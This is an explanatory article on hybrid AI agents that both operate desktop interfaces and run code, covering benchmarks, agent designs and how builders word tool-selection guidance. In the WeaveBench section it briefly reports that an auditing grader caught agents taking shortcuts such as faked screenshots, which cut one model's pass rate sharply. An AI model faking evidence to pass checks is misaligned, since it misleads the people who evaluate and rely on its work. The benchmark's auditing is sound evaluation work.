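# AI agents that both click and run code: how they are told which to use, and what goes wrong

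## What clicking and running code each let an agent see and change

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary computer software to carry out a person's plain-language instructions, such as "total last year's orders and chart them by month." Some agents work through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that a person would use. Each click, keystroke, drag or scroll is a GUI action, which the agent's model usually chooses by looking at a screenshot. Other agents write a Python or shell program and run it on the computer, which is a code action. A hybrid agent can take both kinds of action in one task.

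Hybrid agents, which write and run code and also operate desktop applications, are now ordinary commercial products. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) names Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex among them. Being able to do both makes an agent more capable, but it also makes the agent harder to keep consistent, because code can change a file without any visible change on the screen.

### The loop of observation and action

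Whatever its design, the agent works in a loop. The harness, meaning the software around the model, hands the model an observation of the computer. The model picks an action, and the harness carries it out and returns a new observation. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write this loop as a short formula, and a hybrid agent needs only a wider set of actions to choose from:

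$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t \in A_{\text{GUI}} \cup A_{\text{code}}$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, and $m_t$ whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible action, and $\cup$ means that the next action $a_t$ may come from either set. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Helix*, train a model on nearly the same formula, with a few extra actions for things like ending the task. The formula doesn't favour either set. A click and a forty-line script each count as one action, though the script may rewrite ten thousand cells and the click may only open a menu.

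What the agent observes after an action can depend on the type of action. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a GUI action returns a screenshot, while a shell command returns only its printed output, error messages and exit status, a number that shows whether the program ended normally. The system in *HybridCUA* (2026) returns a screenshot after every action, even when the agent is limited to code, and adds the command's output when there is any. In *OS-Helix*, each code action runs in a new process, so a variable set in one script is gone when the next one starts.

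Papers differ slightly on which actions they count as GUI actions and which as code. *HybridCUA* sends every action through a shell, including calls to PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys. It still counts those calls as GUI actions, which is reasonable because they work on the visible interface. In *OS-Wizard* (2026), code actions are limited to commands specific to each application, which a user could also have entered through its interface.

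### What each way of looking leaves out

For example, a user might have a workbook of 4,000 orders open in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. They want a new column for each order's value after discount and a chart of the monthly totals that is ready to print.

Code is the better tool for filling in the column. A short program can read every row, multiply quantity by price, take off the discount, write the result, and count the rows it had to leave blank. The agent could instead type a formula into the top cell and copy it down, but the screenshot afterwards would show perhaps forty rows. If row 2,317 holds a price typed as text, the screenshot won't show the resulting error. A screenshot shows only what the application has drawn, which leaves out the rows below the window, the sheets behind the front tab, the formula behind a displayed number, and everything on the disk.

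Running code also limits what an agent can see. If a script saves the workbook and prints nothing, the agent gets an empty output and an exit status of zero, which means only that the program ran to its end. Beyond that, the agent learns only what it had the script print, so it may not learn that the figures are wrong or that Calc is still showing an older copy of the document.

For the chart, however, seeing the screen has the advantage over running code. A Python library can add a chart to the file, and a second script can confirm that the chart exists, has twelve bars and uses data from the right cells. But the agent has to look at the chart as Calc draws it to tell whether the month names overlap or the legend covers December. A script could export the chart as an image, but the model would still have to judge a picture. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same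 split more generally, with interfaces exposing rendered and temporary states such as layout, canvases and dialogs, and code exposing structured and lasting ones such as source files, configurations and logs.

A third option is the accessibility interface (AX), the list of named controls and values that an application exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. An agent can use it to find a checkbox called "Show legend", read that it is ticked, and untick it without locating it on the screen. In the workbook task, this suits the chart's settings dialog, where the setting to change is already known and the agent doesn't need to see the dialog to change it.

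*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interface that offers code, AX and GUI together, describes gaps in AX too. What AX exposes depends on the application. Content that an application draws itself may have no entries, and items in a long list may be missing until someone scrolls to them. On Linux, a successful AX call shows that the application received the request, but not whether anything changed. AX data can also be bulky. The standard accessibility listing in the paper's test environment used 30,526 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) for one window of the note-taking program Obsidian, compared with 1,237 in the paper's condensed version.

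One channel can supply information that is missing from another. In one of their recorded runs, the agent typed "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP through AX, but the AX data that came back did not contain the new value. A screenshot showed the word in place, so the agent pressed OK through AX. An agent can thus look through one channel and act through another, and how often it does so depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 used the GUI channel on 189 tasks, and on 59 of them it used that channel only for screenshots and did its desktop work through AX. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same on one task out of 158.

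### The benchmarks and how they score

Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence on hybrid agents. The oldest is OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2024. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a saved virtual machine with the right files and windows open, and a script that inspects the machine's final state and returns a score. Reported results are the average score across tasks. Researchers usually drop the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, leaving 361 of the original 369. Of these, 93 span several applications, 47 use Calc and only 24 concern the operating system itself.

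People scored 72.36% in the original study. Agents have since scored well above that, but on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the tasks, so the scores are only loosely comparable. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results updated on 7 August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which uses code actions, first at 90.2%. The best entry that uses neither code nor accessibility data is Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%.

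OSWorld's checking script examines only the end state, so a file written by code gets the same score as one made by clicking. Li and colleagues found that a command-line agent that saw no pixels matched the accuracy of a vision agent running on the same model, in half the steps. An OSWorld score is therefore weaker evidence of skill at using a graphical interface than the benchmark's name suggests.

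OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks. The median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, against roughly two minutes in the first OSWorld. One example is an expense claim that draws on receipts, emails and bank records, with a new email arriving halfway through. The grader checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Most of these are programmatic checks, and judgments by a model make up 11.53% of the total score. If $s_i$ is the score of task $i$, between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of tasks, then the two published measures are

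$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1].$$

The second sum, Binary, counts only tasks with full credit. An agent that completes one task and earns 90% of the credit on another scores 95% on Partial and 50% on Binary. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 54.8% on Partial and 20.6% on Binary. The leading scores since then come from Steel.dev's leaderboard as of late November 2026, except for the two rows with Hybrid Computer Use, which come from Wang and colleagues.

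| System | Partial | Binary | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI's run on the offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra with Hybrid Computer Use | 72.37% | 32.40% | all 108 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 with Hybrid Computer Use | 72.06% | 35.19% | all 108 tasks |
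| Claude Opus 5 | 68.31% | 31.43% | run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |

The offline subset contains 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). Fable 5.1 leads on both measures, but some of that lead may come from the altered test. The choice of measure matters too: Simular's agent is second on Partial and has the lowest Binary score in the table. (The 72.37% for GPT-6 Astra has nothing to do with the human score of 72.36%, which belongs to the older benchmark.)

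WindowsAgentArena adapts the OSWorld design to Windows and also uses scripts to check the result. It has more than 150 tasks, but papers often run only some of them. Wang and colleagues report a score of 80.86% on 111 tasks for GPT-5.4 with their interface. It got full credit on 88 tasks, partial credit on two and none on 21. *OS-Helix* reports 63.87% for its best model. The benchmark's main use here is to test whether a method tuned on Linux still works on another operating system.

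WeaveBench is the only one of the four that admits a task only if it needs both clicking and running code. In one of its 114 tasks, the agent has to notice a spike of server errors on a dashboard, edit the web server's configuration file, and return to the dashboard to see whether the errors have stopped. The best runs switch between GUI and code a median of 16 times per task. A second AI agent grades each run. It reopens the files, screenshots and logs, scores each deliverable, and rates the run on eight dimensions, such as whether the evidence is authentic. The task's score is the lower of the deliverable score and the average of the eight ratings, but it drops to zero if the grader finds a shortcut such as a faked screenshot. A score of 0.8 or more is a pass. This auditing cut GPT-5.5's pass rate from 53.5% to 33.3%.

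The best pass rate in the June 2026 paper was 41.2%, for Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. No model passed more than 1.8% of the tasks with only the GUI, or more than 3.5% with only the command line. The authors chose the tasks to produce such a gap. They attribute the GUI figure to screenshots filling up the model's context before the task ends, so part of it reflects a memory limit. Wang and colleagues later reported 53.25% on WeaveBench with GPT-5.4, but that is an average score, not a pass rate. Only 24 of the 114 tasks in that run, about 21%, scored 0.8 or higher.

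### Comparing scores across models

Sorting a leaderboard by type of agent doesn't reliably show which way of acting is better, because the agents may also use different models. In the main results table of *OS-Helix*, two models that use only the GUI, Kimi K2.6 (73.07%) and Qwen3.7-Plus (73.33%), score higher on OSWorld than three hybrid systems built on GPT-5 (59.93%, 62.63% and 65.84%). But the two GUI-only models date from April and May 2026, and GPT-5 from August 2025, so the table compares newer models with an older one at least as much as it compares clicking with code. Yang and colleagues call such comparisons "non-controlled". On Yutori's leaderboard the top entry uses code, so judging by rank there would favor code instead. The labels can also be unreliable, since *OS-Helix* lists the agent GTA1 with GPT-5 as GUI-only and Yutori's leaderboard marks it as using code.

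The choice of harness can change an agent's score as much as the choice of model. On WeaveBench, where every harness offered the same GUI tools, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of tasks in Claude Code, 35.1% in OpenClaw and 13.2% in Codex CLI.

A fairer test keeps the model and the harness fixed and changes only whether the agent may run code. Yang and colleagues did this on OSWorld with two Qwen3.5 models, before doing any hybrid training themselves. Access to code made almost no difference to the 27B model, which scored 46.61% without it and 46.50% with it. The 35B-A3B model's overall score rose from 39.20% to 42.84%. Its score on operating-system tasks rose from 37.50% to 69.57%, though there are only 24 of those, while its score on office tasks, which include the spreadsheets, fell from 46.92% to 40.94%.

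## Where the choice is made: ways to build a hybrid agent

In the *OS-Helix* test, a single Qwen3.5 model could both click and run code, and it chose between them at every step. Other hybrid agents split the work among several models, or among several calls to one model. One component then has to assign the next piece of the task, and the components have to pass on what they did. The component that writes code may have no view of the screen, and the one that monitors the screen may get only a short summary of what the code did.

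In the earlier example of the workbook with 4,000 orders, the script that fills the discount column might also print a warning that it left three rows blank because someone had typed their prices as text. The design determines whether that warning reaches the part of the agent that finishes the job.

### A planner that assigns each subtask

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) splits the agent into three parts. An Orchestrator, which never acts on the computer itself, reads the request and a screenshot, plans the work, and gives each subtask to either a Programmer or a GUI Operator. The Programmer writes a Python or shell script, runs it, reads the output and revises the script, for up to 20 rounds. The GUI Operator takes one GUI action at a time and gets a new screenshot after each, for up to 25 steps. The Orchestrator runs on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the Programmer on OpenAI's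 smaller o4-mini, and the GUI Operator on computer-use-preview, which OpenAI trained to operate interfaces.

When a subtask ends, a summarizer model writes a short account of it for the Orchestrator, and the harness clears the memory of the part that did the work. The Orchestrator also gets a screenshot after a GUI subtask. According to the paper's description of the workflow, it gets one after every subtask, but according to the Orchestrator's prompt, it gets none after the Programmer finishes.

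In the workbook task, then, the Orchestrator receives the warning about three blank rows only if the summarizer includes it in its summary, and the GUI Operator that works on the chart receives it only if the Orchestrator passes it on.

Clicking errors can go undetected in a similar way. Song and colleagues give the example of a GUI Operator that mistypes a cell, scrolls down the sheet and stops. The final screenshot shows the lower rows, so the Orchestrator cannot see the mistake. The Orchestrator's instructions can also be wrong before any work starts. It may guess the content of a website that no agent has opened and tell the GUI Operator to act on that guess.

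CoAct-1 scored 60.76% on OSWorld with a limit of 150 steps, and 59.93% with a limit of 100. Song and colleagues also ran it with only one of the two working parts:

| Configuration | All tasks | Office | Daily (browser, mail, video) | Operating system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmer only | 35.73% | 40.88% | 16.17% | 62.50% |
| GUI Operator only | 50.68% | 43.50% | 58.80% | 79.16% |
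| Both | 60.76% | 64.80% | 66.51% | 75.00% |

The gain is largest on office tasks, where the full system scored more than 20 points above either part alone. Having a Programmer available didn't help on the 24 operating-system tasks, where the full system solved 18 and the GUI Operator alone solved 19.

The choice of model mattered more for the Orchestrator than for the Programmer, which writes the code. With o4-mini as Orchestrator and everything else unchanged, the score fell from 60.76% to 43.43%. Replacing o4-mini with the stronger o3 as Programmer gave 58.72%, slightly below the original score. The Orchestrator also plans the task and checks the results, so the 17-point drop can't all come from worse choices between clicking and code. Still, a design in which one model makes every choice depends heavily on that model.

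### Code as one of the GUI agent's actions

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent S3, in which a single GUI agent works through the whole task without an Orchestrator. At any step, it can click, type, or call a code agent to handle the full task or part of it.

The code agent starts with the instruction, a screenshot taken when it is called, and the output of any scripts it has already run in that session. It can run for up to 20 steps, but it gets no new screenshots while it works. It also doesn't receive the GUI agent's earlier history, so a detail that the GUI agent read in an email ten steps earlier is lost unless it is in the instruction or still on the screen.

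This design returns much more information than CoAct-1 does. The GUI agent receives a summary, a list of things to check on the screen, the reason the code agent stopped, a new screenshot, and every script with its output. The warning about the three blank rows would therefore be in the GUI agent's history even if the summary left it out. But the GUI agent may not use the full record, and in some runs it overwrote the code agent's changes because it hadn't recognized them.

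Agent S3 grew out of an earlier system, Agent S2, in which a manager wrote subgoals for a worker to carry out. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first removed the manager and then added the code agent. They measured each stage on OSWorld with GPT-5:

| System | Success rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 73.62 | 2,367 seconds |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9% | 41.39 | 1,133 seconds |
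| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35.12 | 891 seconds |

About two-thirds of the total gain came from removing the manager, a change that has nothing to do with code. According to the paper, this helped because current models can keep a short plan in their own context, while a separate planner's subgoals can go out of date as the task moves on.

The last stage gives the closest estimate of what the code agent adds. It raised the success rate by 4.7 points and cut model calls by 15% and time by 21%. The code agent is the only change the paper names at that stage, but the 4.7 points also include the effect of other changes that came with it. The GUI agent needed instructions on when to call the code agent and how to treat its results, and the model call that reviews progress needed a warning that files might change without a click.

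The starting point wasn't purely GUI either. *UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reuses a function from Agent S2 that writes values directly into spreadsheet cells. If that function was active in the middle row of the table, the 4.7 points understate the difference between clicking alone and clicking plus code.

CoAct-1's own comparison shows a larger gain, 10.1 points, from adding the Programmer to the GUI Operator. One likely reason is that its GUI Operator used an older model that failed more tasks when clicking, which left more tasks where code could help.

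The two designs score about the same when they use the same main model. With o3, Agent S3 scored 61.1% at 100 steps, while CoAct-1 scored 59.93% with o3 as Orchestrator. The gap is about four tasks out of 361, and the two systems used different models for clicking. Dropping the Orchestrator did not visibly lower the score.

Agent S3 also has reported scores of 69.9% and 72.6%, but these are not directly comparable to single-run scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran it ten times on each task and had a judge model pick the best attempt. They used GPT-5 throughout for the first score and split the attempts between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the second.

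### Code first, with the screen as the exception

In Agent S3, an agent that clicks can call one that writes code. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reverses this arrangement. Its main agent has a shell, a file editor, a viewer for image files and a checklist, but no mouse or keyboard. It first looks for where an application stores its data, such as a mail database or an office document, and works on that data directly.

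The main agent calls a GUI subagent only when it can't find a route to the target through files, application data or the structure of a web page, or when the action exists only on the screen, such as dragging a selection across a canvas. A second subagent handles the browser, mostly by reading the page's structure as text. Each subagent starts with an empty context and a short description of its subtask, and returns a short report.

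For the workbook, the main agent would fill the column, read the warning itself and build the chart in code. It would then send the GUI subagent to look at the chart in Calc. This time the visual detail gets lost. If the legend covers December and the subagent reports that the chart looks fine, the main agent has no picture of the window to compare with the report. It could export the chart as an image and open that, but it would first need a reason to doubt the report.

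The GUI subagent took part in 28 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and accounted for 1.1% of the main agent's steps. That percentage understates the GUI work because it counts each delegation as one step, even though a subagent can take up to 50 turns. When the subagent's turns are included, GUI work made up about 11% of all model turns.

On the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct did better than the benchmark's reference agent, which works from screenshots:

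| System on OSWorld 2.0 | Partial | Binary | Cost per task | Model turns per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference agent | 54.8% | 20.6% | about $72 | 103 |
| StateAct | 61.6% | 26.9% | about $7.80 | 155 |

StateAct took more turns but cost about a ninth as much. Its output fell only by about half, from 224,000 to 100,000 tokens per task, so most of the saving must have come from the model's input, a large part of which is screenshots.

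The advantage nearly vanished on short tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, StateAct fully solved 78.4% of tasks and the reference agent 77.3%.

A version with only a shell scored 45.9% on Partial, well below the reference agent. It also lacked the browser subagent and StateAct's final check of the saved result, so the missing GUI explains only part of the drop.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the GUI subagent's model with their own much weaker 31-billion-parameter model. On four shorter benchmarks, this changed the Partial score by at most about two points. On OSWorld 2.0, the score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, and they attribute the drop to harder visual subgoals. But the 28 tasks that used the GUI subagent in the original run would have had to lose about 71 points each, on average, to account for the whole drop. The weaker model probably affected other tasks too, perhaps because the main agent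 used the GUI subagent more often in the second run.

Another of their experiments suggests how much these scores vary by chance. They tried two variants in which subagents could delegate work to further subagents. The subagents used this option on only 7 of the 108 tasks, yet the variants scored 57.6% and 57.9% on Partial, about four points below the standard version. The authors conclude that the extra delegation can't account for the difference. If so, two nearly identical agents can score four points apart on this benchmark, which is more than half of StateAct's 6.8-point lead over the reference agent.

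### One agent with every tool

Wang and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft Research, released Hybrid Computer Use (HCU) in October 2026. HCU keeps the work in one agent instead of dividing it. It adds an AX tool and a GUI tool to an existing general agent such as Codex or Claude Code, which keeps its existing shell. There is no added planner or subagent, and the result of every call goes back into the same context.

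In the workbook task, one model would read the warning about the blank rows, look at the chart, and move the legend through AX, without needing a summary from another model. Its information can still be out of date, for example if a menu has opened since its last screenshot, so HCU checks the live state of the desktop before sending an AX or mouse action.

Wang and colleagues compared HCU with CUA Driver, an open-source interface that offers the same three channels but works through AX in the background when possible, to avoid disturbing the user's desktop. They ran both on all 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, using GPT-6 Astra in Codex with the same shell.

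| Measure | CUA Driver | HCU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial | 68.82% | 72.37% |
| Binary | 31.5% | 32.4% |
| Tool calls per task | 111.7 | 78.4 |
| Mean time per task | 48.42 minutes | 38.25 minutes |
| Cost per task | $10.05 | $10.03 |

The Binary results differ by a single task, 35 against 34. The 3.55-point lead on Partial is about as large as the unexplained gap between the StateAct variants. The savings in calls and time are clearer, although they did not make the runs cheaper. Since both systems are hybrid agents with a shell, the comparison shows how much a better interface helps, but not how much an agent gains from being hybrid.

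A test of GPT-5.4 on the first OSWorld comes closer to measuring each channel's effect separately. Removing AX lowered the average score from 65.59% to 62.79%. Removing the GUI tool changed the score to 66.08%, which is within the normal variation between runs, but the agent needed 12% more steps. Every version kept the shell, so this test doesn't measure how much code contributes either.

Without a planner or routing rule, the choice of channel depends on the model's habits. GPT-5.4 sent 80% of its desktop calls through AX, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent 94% through the GUI tool. After a failed desktop call, GPT-5.4 switched to another channel 37% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 switched after only one of 55 failures. A model with three channels therefore may not try a second one when the first fails.

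### Prewritten tools instead of free-form code

All four designs let a model write any program. A builder can instead supply a fixed set of functions that each do one job. Yang, Yang and colleagues did this with UltraCUA, a pair of models they built at Apple and the University of Hong Kong and trained to choose between GUI actions and such functions.

The team collected 881 functions for ten groups of applications. Some came from software manuals, which list keyboard shortcuts that can replace several menu clicks. Others came from existing agents, and a third group came from scripts that a coding agent had written to solve earlier tasks. The team turned these scripts into reusable functions and tested them automatically. Functions that only press a shortcut are still GUI actions, but the model no longer has to find anything on the screen to use them.

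With a limit of 15 steps, the smaller UltraCUA model scored 28.9% on OSWorld, against 23.4% for the model it started from. The larger one scored 41.0%, against 33.3%. Only part of the improvement came from the functions. After the first stage of training, the smaller model scored 27.0% with them and 25.1% without. Yang and colleagues also tested the functions in a stronger system, in which o3 planned and a separate model located what to click. The functions raised that system's score from 44.0% to 48.2%, about the same gain as Agent S3 got from its code agent.

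A fixed function limits what can go wrong and leaves a clear record. For example, the function that adds a keyboard shortcut to the editor VS Code returns the path of the file it changed, what it did, and where it put the backup. But fixed functions don't cover every task. If nobody has written one for discounting 4,000 orders while skipping prices typed as text, the agent has to click or combine smaller functions. Each added function's description also takes up context, and the team had to limit how many functions it showed the model during training.

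One of UltraCUA's fixed functions opens a terminal and runs a command, so the agent can still write free-form code. In one recorded task, the larger model used this function to install an image-processing program, write a shell script and run the script on a batch of pictures.

### Context, cost and tracing errors

| Design | What chooses between GUI and code | What the code-writing part knows | What it or its helper returns |
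| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoAct-1 | the Orchestrator, for each subtask | the Orchestrator's description of the subtask | a summary |
| Agent S3 | the GUI agent, at any step | the instruction and one screenshot | a summary, a checklist, all scripts and their output |
| StateAct | the main agent, with code as the default | the whole task, but no live view of the screen | a short report from the GUI subagent |
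| HCU | the model, at any call | everything in the shared context | the direct result of each call |

Keeping everything in one context avoids losing information between parts of the system, but the context gets long. With GPT-6 Astra, HCU read 6.9 million tokens per task over 85 steps, or about 81,000 per step. Subagents keep most of what they read out of the main agent's context, but the main agent receives only a report of it.

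It isn't clear which of these matters more. In one of StateAct's tests, the main agent controlled the mouse and keyboard directly and could no longer call the GUI subagent, an arrangement close to HCU's but without AX. The Partial score fell from 61.6% to 51.3%, which suggests that separating the GUI work helped. Yet HCU scored over 72% on the same benchmark with everything in one context. The two results aren't directly comparable, because HCU ran on newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and on a later release of the tasks.

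Costs are equally hard to compare across papers. StateAct's $7.80 per task is lower than HCU's $10.03 with GPT-6 Astra or $22.67 with Claude Opus 5, but each figure depends on the model's prices. Agent S3's $0.72 with GPT-5 comes from the much shorter tasks of the first OSWorld. In StateAct's own comparison, which kept the model the same, the system with more parts and more turns cost less. Cost thus seems to depend less on the number of parts than on how much the model reads in each call and how much of that is screenshots.

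None of these papers measured how easily a person can trace an error, but we can infer some differences from the designs. If the workbook's totals are wrong, someone checking an HCU run can read one log from start to finish. Agent S3's log is nearly as easy to follow, because each code session sits inside the GUI agent's history. In StateAct, the reader has to open a subagent's separate record to find out what the subagent saw before it reported that the chart was fine.

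A failure in CoAct-1 has more possible sources than in the other designs. It could come from the Orchestrator's instruction, the Programmer's script, or a summary that dropped a warning. In one failure that Song and colleagues describe, the request was to hide certain folders in VS Code. The Orchestrator passed the job to the Programmer, which found the right setting but changed it only for the current project, while the task required changing it for the user's whole installation. The request hadn't specified either, so the Orchestrator could have settled the scope before delegating, or the Programmer could have done so before editing the file.

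## How the guidance on choosing a tool is worded

In every design described so far, a model chooses between clicking and running code, and the agent's developers influence that choice mainly through text. They can put this tool-selection guidance in the system prompt, in each tool's description, or in a skill, which is a file of instructions for using certain tools, and HCU uses all three.

Builders have written at least four kinds of rule: a list of task types, a fixed order of tools, a last-resort rule, and a rule about which program holds the data. These rules lead to the same action for many requests, but they lead to different actions for a spreadsheet the user already has open.

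### Lists by type of task

In Agent S3's prompt, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the GUI agent one list of when to use GUI actions and another of when to use the code agent. The first has 13 entries, including file operations, complex formatting, export settings, multi-step workflows, pivot tables and charts. The second is shorter and broader. The GUI agent should hand over the full task if it involves "ANY data manipulation, calculations, or bulk operations", and it can hand over a single part if that part is about data.

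The lists overlap in several places. A pivot table is a calculation, and a chart usually needs a calculation first. "Multi-step workflows" describes almost every OSWorld task. The prompt assigns file operations to the GUI but later says the code agent modifies files and installs packages. The body of the paper assigns file transforms to code, and the package page for the Agent S3 software, *gui agents*, also lists file operations and document formatting under code.

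One way to reconcile the lists is to choose the tool by quantity, so the agent renames one file in the file manager and 300 files with a script. The word "bulk" suggests this reading, but the prompt doesn't state it. The capitalised "ANY" is a rough tiebreaker, since it favours code whenever data is involved.

Song and colleagues require CoAct-1's Orchestrator to try the Programmer first for file operations, such as modifying a spreadsheet. They also warn the Orchestrator that the GUI Operator often makes mistakes, which is another reason to choose code.

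Lists like these are easy to apply because the agent can sort a request just by reading it. But the agent then chooses a tool without considering the state of the computer. "Charts" covers a chart in an open workbook, a chart in a closed one, and a chart that a script will export as an image, and these may call for different tools.

### A fixed order of tools

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an order instead. In the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, there are four steps:

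1. a connector for the service in question (an MCP server, which gives the model direct access to that service), if the user has one
2. Bash, if the task is a shell command
3. the Claude in Chrome extension, if the task is browser work and the user has set the extension up
4. screen control

Anthropic's reasoning is that screen control is the broadest and slowest method, so Claude tries "the most precise tool first".

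The condition for using Bash is the loosest. A shell command can make almost any change to a file, so a model could stop at step two for most office work. Anthropic also reserves screen control for things that nothing else can reach, and its first example is native apps. Calc is a native app, so the example suggests editing a Calc document through the screen, but the order favours Bash, which can easily reach the file.

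Screen control, the last step, isn't available to everyone. On the command line, it is a research preview for macOS, and users on a Pro or Max plan have to switch it on. The permissions also enforce part of the written order by letting screen control view a browser but not click in it. Someone without the Chrome extension therefore can't fall back on screen control to click in a browser.

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives a different order for Cowork, the company's agent for office work: connectors, then the browser, then the screen. The reasons are precision, speed and reliability. For example, fetching messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while clicking through Slack takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

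This order has no step for Bash or any other code, although Cowork writes and runs code, and one of the page's examples is compiling a report from local files. Going by this order, a reader would expect Cowork to edit a local spreadsheet by clicking. Both documents are descriptions for users and don't reproduce Claude's actual instructions, which may contain conditions that the documents leave out.

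The more precise tool is usually also the faster one. But when a document is open, a script can be the fastest way to edit it and get every cell exactly right, yet change a different copy from the one the user is looking at.

### The screen as a last resort

StateAct's main agent uses the GUI subagent only for subgoals that Yang and colleagues call "irreducibly visual". A subgoal qualifies if the agent has searched for a path to the data and found none, or if the effect exists only on the screen. The second condition covers dragging on a canvas, closing a dialog that no script can reach, and reading a value that appears nowhere else.

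Unlike the second condition, which depends on the subgoal, the first depends on how thoroughly the agent has searched. The agent starts with the model's knowledge of where common programs keep their data. If that isn't enough, it searches the disk with commands such as `find` and `grep`, or opens a database with `sqlite3`. The paper doesn't state a limit on this search. An agent that stops after two commands may treat a subgoal as visual when a longer search would have let it edit the data directly.

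The opposite mistake can do more harm. The agent may find a file that only looks like the target, such as an exported copy, or a file that an application is about to overwrite. The first condition applies only when the agent finds no path at all, so an agent that finds a misleading path keeps working in code.

Yang and colleagues say code stops helping with visual outcomes, which include chart appearance, page layout and image editing. An agent asked for a chart should therefore create it with code and judge its appearance on the screen.

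### Where the state lives

Wang and colleagues base the choice on which program currently holds the thing that the agent has to change. The HCU skill contains a table with a reason for every row, which comes down to this:

| What the agent has to change | Where it should make the change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files that no running application has open | the shell, with a library or command made for that format | exact, and easy to check by reading the file |
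| A document open in an application | that application, through AX, with the GUI for what AX lacks | the application saves its own copy |
| Settings | the settings dialog, or the configuration file if the application is closed or rereads it | a running application can write its old settings back |
| Web pages and signed-in sites | the user's open browser session | the login, cookies and tabs exist only there |
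| Images, drawings and layout | the editor, with AX for menus and the GUI for pixels and dragging | drawn objects have no names to address |
| Mail, messages and calendars | the client application, through AX | the client handles sending and syncing |

There is an exception for open documents. If neither AX nor the GUI can reach a property, the agent saves and closes the document, edits the file with code, and reopens it.

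The agent may also use code on open applications. Some running programs offer an automation interface, such as a browser's debugging port, that lets a script act inside the program. The agent should look for such an interface once, early on, and use AX or the GUI if the attempt fails. This limits the search much more tightly than StateAct does, which leaves it open-ended.

A separate instruction requires all mouse and keyboard input to the desktop to go through HCU's own tools, so the agent can't click or press keys from a Python program the way *HybridCUA* does. Input from elsewhere would bypass HCU's checks and make its record of the desktop out of date.

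The last row of the table conflicts with StateAct, whose agent looks for the mail or calendar data and edits it directly. In one recorded run, the agent wrote a calendar file in code and used the GUI subagent only to look at the result in GNOME Calendar. The run got full credit, so editing the data directly can work. Wang and colleagues' concern about sending and syncing probably matters more for a real account than for a test calendar on one machine.

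The reasons in the table might help a model with cases the table leaves out. For example, a model that knows why an open document belongs to its application could apply the same logic to an open drawing or database. Agent S3's lists don't include reasons. But Wang and colleagues tested the skill only as a whole, so it isn't known whether the reasons make a difference.

The skill also lets the agent change a setting directly if it knows the setting's name. Otherwise, the agent should find the name in the application's menus and dialogs, or through one narrow search of the manual.

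Song and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in CoAct-1. A user wanted the cursor to stay in VS Code's debug console during debugging. The Programmer searched for settings containing words like "debug" and "console" but missed the right one because that setting concerns what happens when the program stops at a breakpoint. HCU's rule would have sent the agent to the settings screen. That might have helped, though an agent that searched there for the same words could have missed the setting again.

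### One request under each rule

Suppose a workbook of 4,000 orders is open in Calc. The user corrected a price a minute ago and hasn't saved, and now writes, "Add a total column and a chart of the monthly totals." The table shows the result of applying each rule as written, with Anthropic's two orders listed separately.

| Rule | Total column | Chart | What the agent must know first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
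| Agent S3 | code, on the saved file | code or GUI, depending on how the agent reads the lists | what type of work each part is |
| Claude Code | Bash, on the saved file | Bash, on the saved file | which connectors exist, and whether a shell command can do the job |
| Cowork | clicking and typing in Calc | clicking in Calc | which connectors exist |
| StateAct | code, on the saved file | code, with a GUI subagent to look at the result | whether there is a path to the data |
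| HCU | Calc, through AX | Calc, through AX, with the GUI for dragging and placement | whether an application has the workbook open |

Agent S3's prompt can be read two ways here because its two lists conflict. The total column is a calculation, so under the "ANY" rule the GUI agent should hand over the full task, including the chart. But charts are on the GUI list, which is a reason to split the request and hand over only the column.

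Agent S3 (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues) also instructs its code agent to find the open file in the screenshot and edit it in place, whereas HCU treats a file being open as a reason not to edit it at all.

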